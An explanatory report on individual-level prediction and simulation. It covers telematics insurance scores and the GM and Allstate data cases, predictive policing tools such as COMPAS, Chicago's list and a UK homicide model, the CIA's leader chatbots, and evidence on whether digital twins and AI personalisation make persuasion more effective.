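The best evidence comes from a major American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, which the insurer combined into one score. Jin and Vasserman followed more than a million of the insurer's customers, most of them never monitored, in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. They compared the monitored customers' scores with their claims in the six months after monitoring ended.

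Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims, even after the researchers allowed for the factors already in the price. Compared with unmonitored drivers, the best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer claims and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. The average customer made only 0.05 liability claims (for harm to other people or their property) every six months, or one in ten years. These are the approximate rates for each group, and what they imply if claims happen at random at a constant rate:

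| | Best-scoring fifth | Unmonitored drivers | Worst-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability claims per six months | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Chance of no claim in six months | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| Chance of no claim in five years | 82% | 61% | 50% |

People in the worst group claim three and a half times as often as those in the best, but nearly all of them make no claim in the next six months. The study could score only volunteers, so the scores might work differently for people who would refuse monitoring.

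Some of this predictive power may come from how much people drive. *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features* (2022) measures how often a model gives a higher score to a driver who made a claim than to one who didn't, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model given only the distance, the number of journeys and the days of recording was right about 70% of the time. Models given only data on how people drove never got above 60%. The results varied a lot between test samples, but they suggest that an odometer reading could replace much of the tracking.

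*Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) found that driving data alone predicted claims at a major European insurer better than traditional factors alone, and that combining the two worked best. However, the driving data came from the same period as the claims, whereas an insurer setting next year's price has data only on past driving.

### Why a weak prediction pays

Even a perfect risk score would correlate only weakly with claims. In Jin and Vasserman's model, each driver has an underlying claim rate, and claims occur at random at that rate. The rates average 0.05 claims per six months, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance in claims is therefore about 0.0525, of which 0.05 comes from chance and 0.0025 (0.05²) from differences between drivers. A score that gave every driver's exact rate would explain only about 5% of the variance (0.0025/0.0525), which is a correlation of 0.22.

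The insurer can still make money, because it only needs to be right about the average cost of each group. Suppose half of all drivers have good scores and cost an average of $300 a year to insure, while the other half cost $500. Insurer A has no scores and charges everyone $420, for an average profit of $20 per driver. Insurer B has the scores and charges drivers with good ones $360. Those drivers switch to B, which earns an average of $60 on each without knowing which ones will crash. A is left with drivers who cost $500 and pay $420, so it has to raise its price.

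Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring raised the insurer's annual profit by $7.90 per driver, or 23.6%, and cost its competitors $6.20. The average driver gained the equivalent of $11.60. The insurer did not raise prices for people who refused monitoring, and the researchers calculate that a large surcharge would not have been profitable, because too many of them would have gone to competitors.

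Customers whose scores are wrong pay too much or too little. Those who pay too much will struggle to prove it, because even five years without a claim is weak evidence of safe driving. In the table above, half of the worst-scoring drivers would also go five years without a claim.

Predictions about one person can be very uncertain. In *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), which uses a synthetic copy of data from a Canadian telematics programme, a model predicts 0.22 claims a year for one driver, with an upper bound of 0.39 at 80% confidence. An insurer would normally base the premium on the 0.22 figure.

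If an insurer keeps its scores to itself, as in Jin and Vasserman's study, a driver given a bad score by mistake can go to a competitor that hasn't seen it. But changing insurer may not help if a data broker sells the same faulty record to many insurers.

### General Motors and Allstate

General Motors (GM) supplied data to such brokers. Between 2016 and 2024, it enrolled millions of people in Smart Driver, a programme it promoted as a way to drive more safely. State attorneys general alleged that GM sold the data without permission to brokers, who resold them to insurers. The insurers used the data to set premiums and sometimes to raise them, according to Stempel (2026), in *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*.

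Most customers in GM's programme signed up while buying a car at a dealership, where staff allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling them. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that insurers could see when each trip started and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated hard, and whether they broke the speed limit. GM also allegedly wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them. GM later removed them from the programme without telling them, but did not withdraw the data that brokers and insurers already had.

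On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia. The case covers nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so the payment to the states is about $21 per driver. GM must now get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares their driving data. GM said the settlement reinforces steps it had already taken. In May, it had agreed to pay California $12.75 million, and a separate Texas lawsuit continues.

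The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also banned GM from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The FTC says drivers may still send their data directly to an insurer in return for a discount.

Texas sued Allstate, a large insurer, in January 2025, claiming that the company and its subsidiary Arity had paid app developers millions of dollars to include tracking software in phone apps such as Life360, which families use to share their locations. The software allegedly recorded movements every 15 seconds or less and helped to build a database on more than 45 million Americans, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025).

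That April, a Texas judge ruled that the state could not sue Allstate Corporation or an Arity company there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). But the law firm Daniel Stark writes that the judge dismissed only the claims against Arity, and that Texas has appealed.

Drivers have also brought a proposed class action in Chicago. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including those about wiretapping and credit reporting. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* reports that Allstate pointed to user agreements, which the judge declined to consider at that stage. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

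The plaintiffs say the software could not reliably tell whether a phone's owner was driving. According to KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*, they claim that Arity misreported their driving, including when they were passengers. If so, someone who often took taxis could have had the taxi drivers' driving recorded as their own.

### Should people pay for their own risk?

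Insurers usually defend risk scores with the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that each customer should pay their own expected cost. A driver with a 4% chance of a $10,000 claim would pay $400, plus a share of the overheads. Charging everyone the same price makes careful drivers pay for reckless ones. It can also cause careful drivers to leave, which raises the price for those who remain and causes more people to leave.

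Driving data can also let insurers price people on their own driving rather than their group's average. A careful 19-year-old pays a high premium because other 19-year-olds crash often, and monitoring gives them a way to show that they drive safely.

The strongest argument for monitoring is that people drive better when they know they are being monitored. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers had about 30% fewer claims while the device was active. They estimate that without this effect, the programme's total economic benefit would fall by 64%, from $13.30 to $4.80 per driver per year. This argument cannot justify secret monitoring, since people who don't know that an insurer is watching have no reason to drive more carefully.

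One objection is that insurance exists to share losses. An insurer that could predict perfectly would charge $10,000 to a driver who was about to cause a $10,000 crash, which would make the policy worthless. Chance plays too large a part in car accidents for this to happen soon, but some inherited diseases are much more predictable, and nobody can reduce that risk by being careful. The argument that careful customers would leave is also weaker where the law requires everyone to have insurance. These customers can switch insurers but cannot leave the market, so if regulators banned all insurers from using a factor to set prices, no competitor could use it to attract the customers who are cheapest to insure.

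Another objection is that insurers can use proxies, which are factors that stand in for a protected trait such as race. Average credit scores differ between racial groups in the United States, so an insurer that uses credit scores can charge some groups more without knowing anyone's race. Credit scores are also useful to insurers. In *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020), credit score and years without a claim were the only traditional factors among the 13 most important predictors, and the other 11 came from driving data.

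Driving data might predict well enough for insurers to manage without credit scores, but the European study gives them a reason to keep traditional factors, since combining these with driving data worked best. Driving data can also be unfair. A score that penalises night driving will cost a hospital cleaner on the night shift more than an office worker. The software in *From Explaining to Enabling* suggests ways for drivers to lower their predicted risk, including giving up rush-hour driving altogether, which few commuters could do.

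Price optimisation can't be defended as actuarially fair, because two people with the same expected cost would pay different prices, and the one who never compares quotes would pay more. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver in their data lost $284 a year by not switching to a better offer, so insurers stand to gain a lot from predicting who will stay. They report that American regulators generally don't allow price optimisation in car insurance, and that 15 states explicitly ban it.

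A risk score can have a similar effect, though. The insurer in their study could charge some safe drivers a higher markup because competitors couldn't see the scores and undercut it. When the researchers simulated forcing the insurer to share its scores, it had less reason to offer discounts for monitoring, fewer drivers signed up, and customers ended up worse off.

### What a twin would add

European insurers are adopting generative AI quickly, but mostly for purposes other than simulating specific people. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers already used generative AI, mostly in trials. The main uses include document processing, writing and support for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), according to XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails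 in place* (2026).

The closest documented product is a "customer digital twin" at the insurer Generali. Qorus' *Customer Digital Twin (powered by PersonaX)* (2026) describes it as a way to test ideas on AI-based customer segments in hours instead of weeks. The product simulates groups, so it is more like demographic personas than twins of individual policyholders.

*InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used general profiles, with Meta's Llama 3.3 simulating people deciding whether to buy flood insurance. The model ranked people correctly, for instance by rating those with more education as more likely to buy, but its probability estimates were poor until the researchers gave it access to survey results. The study compared the estimates with averages derived from a survey, so it did not test predictions about real individuals. A correct ranking can be enough for employers, but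 insurers also need accurate probabilities because premiums depend on the size of the risk.

An insurer could use a twin of a policyholder to predict behaviour it has never asked them about, such as whether they would exaggerate a claim after a burglary, whether they would skip their medication if they felt better, and how much their premium could rise before they left.

The insurer could check the twin's answer about price rises against its records of which customers left. But it could also use those records to train a conventional risk score, so the twin might add little. A health insurer could partly check the answer about medication against pharmacy refills. CVS Health already uses twins to study why patients stop taking their medicines.

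Exaggerated claims are much harder to predict, because insurers know only about the cases they catch, and the Columbia twins showed signs of giving the respectable answer too often. If a twin did predict that a customer would be dishonest, this might be because the customer had been unusually frank in an interview or survey.

Even inaccurate twins might be profitable for an insurer that uses them to screen claims for exaggeration. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 claimants exaggerate, and the twins flag 30% of them along with 10% of the honest claimants. The insurer investigates 1,100 people, of whom 950 are honest. If each investigation costs $100 and each exaggerated claim it uncovers saves $1,000, the insurer spends $110,000 and saves $150,000. The 950 honest claimants wait longer for their money, and the insurer has little financial reason to avoid these delays unless they cause customers to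 leave.

Twins would also lack the main benefit of monitoring, which is that drivers who know about the device in the car can lower their premiums by driving more carefully. Customers who know that the insurer is simulating them from their emails and survey answers have a reason to write more carefully, but that won't prevent accidents.

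## Use in policing and intelligence

Police forces, courts and probation services use risk scores to help decide whom to watch, detain or supervise closely. The best-known examples are Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence, the American reoffending score COMPAS and a British project to predict homicide. The CIA has built chatbots that imitate individual foreign leaders. These are effectively digital twins, whereas the risk scores are not.

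Police act on one person at a time, and a mistake can take away that person's privacy or freedom. An insurer, by contrast, can profit from a weakly predictive score because its errors cancel out over thousands of customers.

### Why most flagged people are innocent

Serious crimes are rare, so even a fairly accurate tool can flag mostly people who will not commit one. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people will commit a certain offence, and a tool flags 80 of those 100 people and 990 (10%) of the other 9,900. Of the 1,070 people flagged, only 80 (7.5%) will commit the offence.

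Changing one number at a time shows what drives this result:

| | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,070 | 80 | 7.5% |
| The tool catches all 100 future offenders | 1,090 | 100 | 9.2% |
| The tool wrongly flags 1% of the others, not 10% | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| 10% of people will commit the offence, not 1% | 1,700 | 800 | 47% |
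| 0.1% of people will commit the offence | 1,007 | 8 | 0.8% |

Even if a tool flags every future offender, most of the people it flags will be innocent, because people who will not offend are a much larger group. The share of flags that are correct depends far more on the base rate (the share of people who will commit the offence) and on how often the tool flags people who will not offend than on how many offenders it catches.

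More than nine in ten of the people flagged by the tool in the original example are innocent, but accurate figures could still make it look impressive in a brochure. Its predictions are right for 90% of people, although flagging nobody would be right for 99%. A flagged person is about 33 times as likely to offend as an unflagged one.

### Chicago's list

In 2013, the Chicago Police Department began a Strategic Subjects List of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version predicted only who would become a homicide victim. Its model used just two numbers (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). The first was how many of the people arrested alongside someone had later become homicide victims. The second was the number of victims among others arrested alongside those people.

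After reviewing the scores, the police put 426 people on the list. Chicago had 405 homicides over the following year, and three of the victims were on the list. The people listed were killed at more than 20 times the rate of former arrestees who had no links to past victims. But fewer than 1% of them were killed that year, and more than 99% of the city's homicide victims were not on the list.

Headquarters gave district commanders almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Most commanders told officers to contact the people listed. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal scheme, in which the commander or a deputy visited people together with someone from a non-profit that arranged services for former offenders.

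Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and detected no difference in their risk of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had started months earlier.

However, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is based on only nine arrests, and the researchers could not establish the cause. The police attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, officers were using a list of likely victims to find culprits. The arrests would also be poor evidence that the list was accurate, because the list had helped to cause them.

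The model's developers later reported much better results for a newer version. Of the 400 people it scored highest, 29% became involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the department stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, Chicago's inspector general criticised them as unreliable and warned that people could face consequences for arrests that had never led to a conviction.

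### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely used in the United States. It rates people from 1 to 10 and groups them as low, medium or high risk. Unlike most such tools, it takes account of a person's neighbourhood and their parents' criminal history.

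In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where judges used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 61% had a new arrest within two years. For violent crime, the figure was only 20%. The errors also differed by race:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
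| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups. The last row of the table supports Northpointe's claim.

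Both sides' calculations were correct. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will be rearrested, but only 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool catches 70% of the people who will be rearrested, and 70% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. Among people who will not be rearrested, it wrongly flags 150 of 500 in the first group (30%) and 60 of 800 in the second (7.5%). Computer scientists and statisticians, including Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that no imperfect score can equalise all of these rates when the groups' base rates differ.

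A court therefore has to choose which kind of equality to prioritise. For someone in jail awaiting trial, the share of harmless people rated dangerous seems more relevant. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the score can count that difference as a difference in risk, and no choice of formula can fix this.

### The British homicide project

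In April 2025, the Guardian reported that the British government was developing a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. The story came from documents that the civil liberties group Statewatch had obtained through freedom of information requests. The Ministry of Justice published the project's results that December in the report by Setchi and colleagues.

The project covered 274,811 people in England and Wales who had at least one conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015. The researchers used about 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police records to predict whether a court would convict each person of serious violence over the next nine years. Serious violence included homicide and other offences that caused serious harm, but not sexual offences. Courts convicted 4.2% of the group of such an offence in that period.

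The researchers held back some people's data to test the models. Of the men whom the best model flagged, 18% went on to commit serious violence. For women, the figure was 4.5%, though it is based on a small number of cases. The model's predictions were right for 93.5% of the men, but predicting that no man would commit serious violence would have been right for about 95.5%. The published figures imply that the model flagged only around a fifth of the men who went on to commit serious violence.

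Violence in custody was the most precise warning sign for men and could still be useful. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later, which would be a risk of about 17%. More sophisticated methods predicted little better than ordinary regression, and adding local police records did not improve the model.

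The dispute over whose data the project used is harder to settle. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to one of the requests, says the project acquired police data only on people in the convicted group. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since someone with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim.

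Statewatch also objected to the use of data on mental health, addiction and self-harm, which officials had expected to have "significant predictive power". Psychiatric and psychological problems turned out to be fairly weak predictors, although depression and similar problems somewhat improved predictions for women.

Setchi and colleagues found no clear ethnic differences in how often the model wrongly flagged people, after controlling for differences in base rates and other characteristics. But the COMPAS dispute was largely about whether that kind of adjustment is fair. A group with a higher base rate could still have more of its harmless members flagged.

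The model is not in use. The ministry said in 2023 that the work was for research only and would not affect anyone's path through the justice system, although Statewatch found references to "future operationalisation" in the documents. The final report recommends adding prison behaviour to the ministry's existing scores and encourages police forces to develop their own.

Those scores already affect many people. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports 9,420 assessments in one week using OASys, the system that prison and probation staff use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The scores and staff judgement both inform reports to judges and decisions about supervision. Prisoners have complained that they could not get false information about themselves corrected. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence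 in Probation*, report that a new system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths was due to replace OASys during 2026. The new system also uses statistics on past reoffending.

### Programmes in 2026

Like Chicago's, several older policing tools are no longer in use. Philadelphia used a model to predict serious reoffending by people on probation from 2009 to 2017, and police in Durham, England, used a similar one from 2016 to 2021. But outside the European Union, which bans some predictions of individual crime, governments are still starting or proposing new programmes.

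PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* describes how the US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras to record licence plates and an algorithm to flag vehicles as suspicious based on their starting point, destination and route. Agents may then tip off local police, who stop the driver for another reason, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener.

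Financial records can also prompt a traffic stop. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reports that Border Patrol units analyse the financial activity of people not suspected of any specific crime and pass on names to local police. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* adds that in one such stop in Montana, the officer could cite an obstructed licence plate as the reason. A driver who doesn't know about the prediction can't challenge it in court.

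The Border Patrol's parent agency told CBS News that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of licence-plate readers, but that it withholds operational details for national security reasons. Without those details, it is hard for outsiders to work out how many innocent drivers the police stop for each smuggler they catch. The number could be very large, since very few drivers on American roads are smugglers.

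Immigration officers also use software to decide where to look for people. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. An officer testified that a lead from ELITE had prompted a raid in Oregon, but did not know what data the tool used to make its recommendations.

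In Britain, Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* reports that Avon and Somerset Police created at least 23 models that estimated, among other things, who would commit burglary, miss a court date or become a victim of domestic abuse. Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, has suggested using prediction to identify the 1,000 most dangerous men, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. Picking 1,000 men out of millions would be an extreme case of the rare-event problem. Searching only among men with records of serious violence would wrongly flag fewer men, because the base rate is higher, but would miss anyone without a record.

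### In defence of prediction

Police and probation officers have to decide whom to watch or supervise with or without a score, and their hunches are sometimes wrong too. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. Scores can also make decisions more consistent across officers. ProPublica could calculate how often COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants, which would be hard to do for a judge's private impressions.

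This is a good argument for using scores with people who already have convictions and detailed records. It is much weaker for flagging drivers by their route, because research on reoffending does not show that an algorithm would do better at this than an experienced border agent.

Predictions can also be used to decide whom to help. If the 1,070 people flagged in the first example each got a mentor, and mentoring prevented a quarter of the offences, that would be 20 fewer offences, or one for every 54 people mentored. The 990 people who would never have offended would get a mentor they didn't need, which is wasteful but does them little harm. Having police search their homes instead would be a serious injustice. Saunders and colleagues likewise say that false positives matter less when the response is cheap and benign, but can become a huge problem when it is invasive.

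Chicago shows how easily a plan to help people can turn into more policing. The city identified people in danger, and every district had officers who could visit them, but few districts had any help to offer. Other programmes that focused on small groups of violent offenders have shown promising results, but police and community groups chose the participants without an algorithm.

Some legal scholars worry less about predictions in policing than in sentencing, because a judge will review the case before anyone is punished. But a judge may never review the case of someone the police only watch, visit or stop.

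### Simulated foreign leaders

The CIA has long written profiles of foreign leaders to prepare American presidents for meetings with them. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage*, a review by a Washington think tank of declassified documents from 1961 to 1987, judges that the agency was good at working out what African leaders wanted. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a newer tool that lets analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers, who answer back. Unusually for the agency, it wants the public to know about the project, according to Nover, in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*

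Little is publicly known about how well the chatbot works. The CIA could test it by recording its predictions before a summit, then comparing them with the leader's actions and with human analysts' predictions. This would take years, because each leader makes few major decisions and the circumstances keep changing. A leader's speeches are an unreliable guide to what they would accept in private, so a model that relied on them might just repeat the official position. The agency's secret intelligence might help the model avoid this.

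Even an imperfect simulation of a leader can help a negotiator prepare for talks. The negotiator can try out an offer on the chatbot, notice an objection nobody had thought of and prepare an answer. If the real leader never raises it, the negotiator has lost only a little time. The negotiator can also quickly correct a mistaken prediction once the leader responds in person. Using the simulation to decide whether an adversary would retaliate against a military strike is riskier, because the government would discover its mistake only after the attack.

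By contrast, if the police simulated a citizen to decide whether to put them under surveillance, that citizen would probably not know about the simulation, could not correct it, and would suffer the consequences of any error. The police would also be looking for a few dangerous people among thousands, which is much harder than exploring how one well-documented person might react to an offer.

Current digital twins are poorly suited to finding the few most dangerous people in a population. The correlation across people between the answers of the Columbia group's twins and the real survey answers averaged 0.20. Suppose twins predicted dangerousness equally well, and both predicted and actual dangerousness followed a bell curve. If the police watched the 100 people out of 10,000 with the highest predicted dangerousness, they would be watching only about three of the 100 most dangerous.

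## Use in persuasion and manipulation

Police forces have to find a few dangerous people among thousands. A persuader usually knows whom to address and wants to know what to say to them. A digital twin could help in four steps:

1. A language model writes, say, 20 versions of a message.
2. The recipient's twin reads each version and predicts how the recipient would react.
3. The software sends the version with the best predicted reaction.
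4. If the recipient responds, the software adds the response to the twin's prompt for next time.

Companies already sell parts of this. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Outset and Listen Labs as sellers of twins based on interviews, and Aaru, Simile and Expected Parrot as sellers of simulated reactions to marketing messages, among other things. Clients normally use these simulations to choose one message for a whole group. For example, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a test of three opening messages for a music and wellbeing service on 1,000 simulated young users. A message that began with a check-in raised simulated trust by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with one that emphasised science. When the researchers removed the individual descriptions, the gain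 almost disappeared. This shows that the descriptions affected the result, but not which simulation is closer to real users.

To choose the best message for one person, a twin has to rank the messages correctly for that person. Unlike in screening, it doesn't need to rank that person correctly against others. Some messages work better on almost everybody, and a sender can find those without using twins, by testing messages on a small group. A twin is therefore useful only if people differ in which message works best on them and the twin can predict those differences.

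### Tailoring and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of manipulation, but it usually means influencing people by exploiting a weakness in their judgement, or by hiding something that would make them resist, instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Tailoring a message to someone therefore isn't always manipulation.

Suppose Maya has told an interviewer that she smokes when work is stressful and gambles when she is lonely. A stop-smoking service she has joined sends her a breathing exercise just before her weekly deadline. A betting company sends her a free bet late on a Sunday evening, when it expects her to be alone. Both use personal information to time their messages. But the breathing exercise helps Maya do something she has already decided to do, and the service could tell her why it sent the message without weakening the effect. The free bet works because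 it arrives when she finds it hardest to resist, and it would probably work less well if the company honestly explained why it sent it.

Persuasion for a good cause can still be manipulative. If the stop-smoking service invented a statistic to frighten Maya, it would be manipulating her even if she quit as a result.

Twins could also lead to manipulation that nobody planned. If the software sends whichever of 20 messages scores best with Maya's twin, it may choose one that exploits her loneliness, and the sender may never check why that message scored best. The European Union bans some manipulative AI systems, but a sender who wanted to avoid manipulation would still have to inspect the chosen messages or keep facts such as her loneliness out of the twin.

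### Predicting what people think of a message

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested digital twins on stop-smoking messages. It used ratings from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planning to within a month. Each person had rated 10 of 124 messages on a five-point scale for content quality and for how much the message would help with cravings and with quitting.

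The twins received facts about each smoker, such as how many cigarettes they smoked a day and how motivated they were to quit, and the smoker's ratings of seven messages. The twins then predicted the smoker's ratings of the other three messages.

| Share of ratings predicted exactly | Content | Help with cravings | Help with quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model without the person's past ratings | 39% | 34% | 33% |
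| Best twin | 49% | 45% | 49% |

Conventional statistical models scored between 30% and 38%. When Han and colleagues merged the five ratings into three categories (negative, neutral and positive), the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

However, the comparison favours the twins because none of the baselines had the person's past ratings. The conventional models also used only facts about the person, so they predicted the same rating for every message. Some people rate nearly everything "very good", and seven ratings are enough to reveal that habit. A rule that repeated each person's usual rating might have done quite well, but it would be useless for choosing a message. The study did not include such a rule, so it is unclear how well the twins could predict which messages each smoker preferred.

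Han and colleagues also used the twins' predictions to pick the most promising messages from the pool. Real smokers rated these messages higher on average than randomly chosen ones, and less than half a point below the best possible selection. But the researchers made these comparisons using ratings they already had. They did not send anyone a message that a twin had picked, or measure whether anyone stopped smoking.

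Deng and colleagues tested ranking more directly. They interviewed 293 American homeowners about windows and doors, built twins from the interviews, and had the twins predict reactions to real mailers, commercials and advertising claims. The twins predicted ratings of the mailers and commercials with about 74% accuracy, counting partial credit for near misses, and demographic personas with about 73%. The homeowners ranked the claims in sets of three. The reported correlations imply that the twins put a pair of claims in the same order as the person about 67% of the time, compared with 63% to 66% for the personas and 50% for guessing.

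People often reacted to the adverts quickly and intuitively, while their twins reasoned more deliberately. Showing a twin how the person had reacted to one advert improved its predictions of how they would rate another.

What people say about a message can also differ from what they do. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used records from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. When one of two headlines had clearly won more clicks, Claude Opus 5.5 picked it 72% of the time. A much smaller model was right 54% of the time when asked which headline it would click, and 86.5% after training on past clicks. Before this training, it favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing reduced clicks.

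These were predictions about a whole audience, and a model trained on past clicks is more like a risk score than a twin. Adding simulated people doesn't necessarily improve such predictions. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Jung and An, 2026) found that a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single generic reader did. Information about the real reader was more useful. On another set of news clicks, a model given the reader's history in its prompt did as well as one trained on clicks.

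### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether personalised messages are more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that political messages were no more persuasive when tailored to demographic facts, but say they expect other methods to find an advantage.

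The best-known positive result is in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time.

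This comparison combines the effect of the personal facts with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The paper originally reported a significant advantage for the personalised version, but in *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error, and the advantage is no longer significant (p = 0.07). The estimate is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the data are compatible with anything from 3% lower to 128% higher. Having the same facts did not make human debaters significantly more or less persuasive.

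*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect far more precisely, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest added the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it to the prompt. The other two also used nine facts about the person's demographics and politics, one to train the persuading model and the other to train a second model that chose its replies.

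Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
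| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |

Among these experiments, choosing the best of several replies came closest to testing messages on a twin. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. The scoring model is closer to a risk score than to a twin, because it learned from other people's reactions.

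Selecting replies this way also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The second model learned to pick whatever seemed likely to change people's minds, although nobody had told it to prefer false claims. A twin could end up choosing a manipulative message in the same way.

### Why the findings differ

The two main experiments may not disagree. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, so their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Small studies are also more likely to attract attention when chance makes an effect look large.

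*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of personalisation: signalling that a message is meant for the recipient, giving people information about themselves, and matching the content to what drives their behaviour. Demographic facts are a poor guide for the third kind, because two 45-year-old women who vote the same way may oppose a policy for different reasons.

The format probably matters too, because personal data has less to add in a conversation than in an advert. A chatbot with no prior information about someone can still answer their specific objections, such as "but who would pay for it?", whereas a generic advert is the same for every reader.

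The effects of personalised appeals can vary even when the method stays the same. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 people each. Everyone read six fundraising posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, some to a different kind of person, and some were generic. In the first experiment, the main effect was that posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse, while in the second, personalisation helped.

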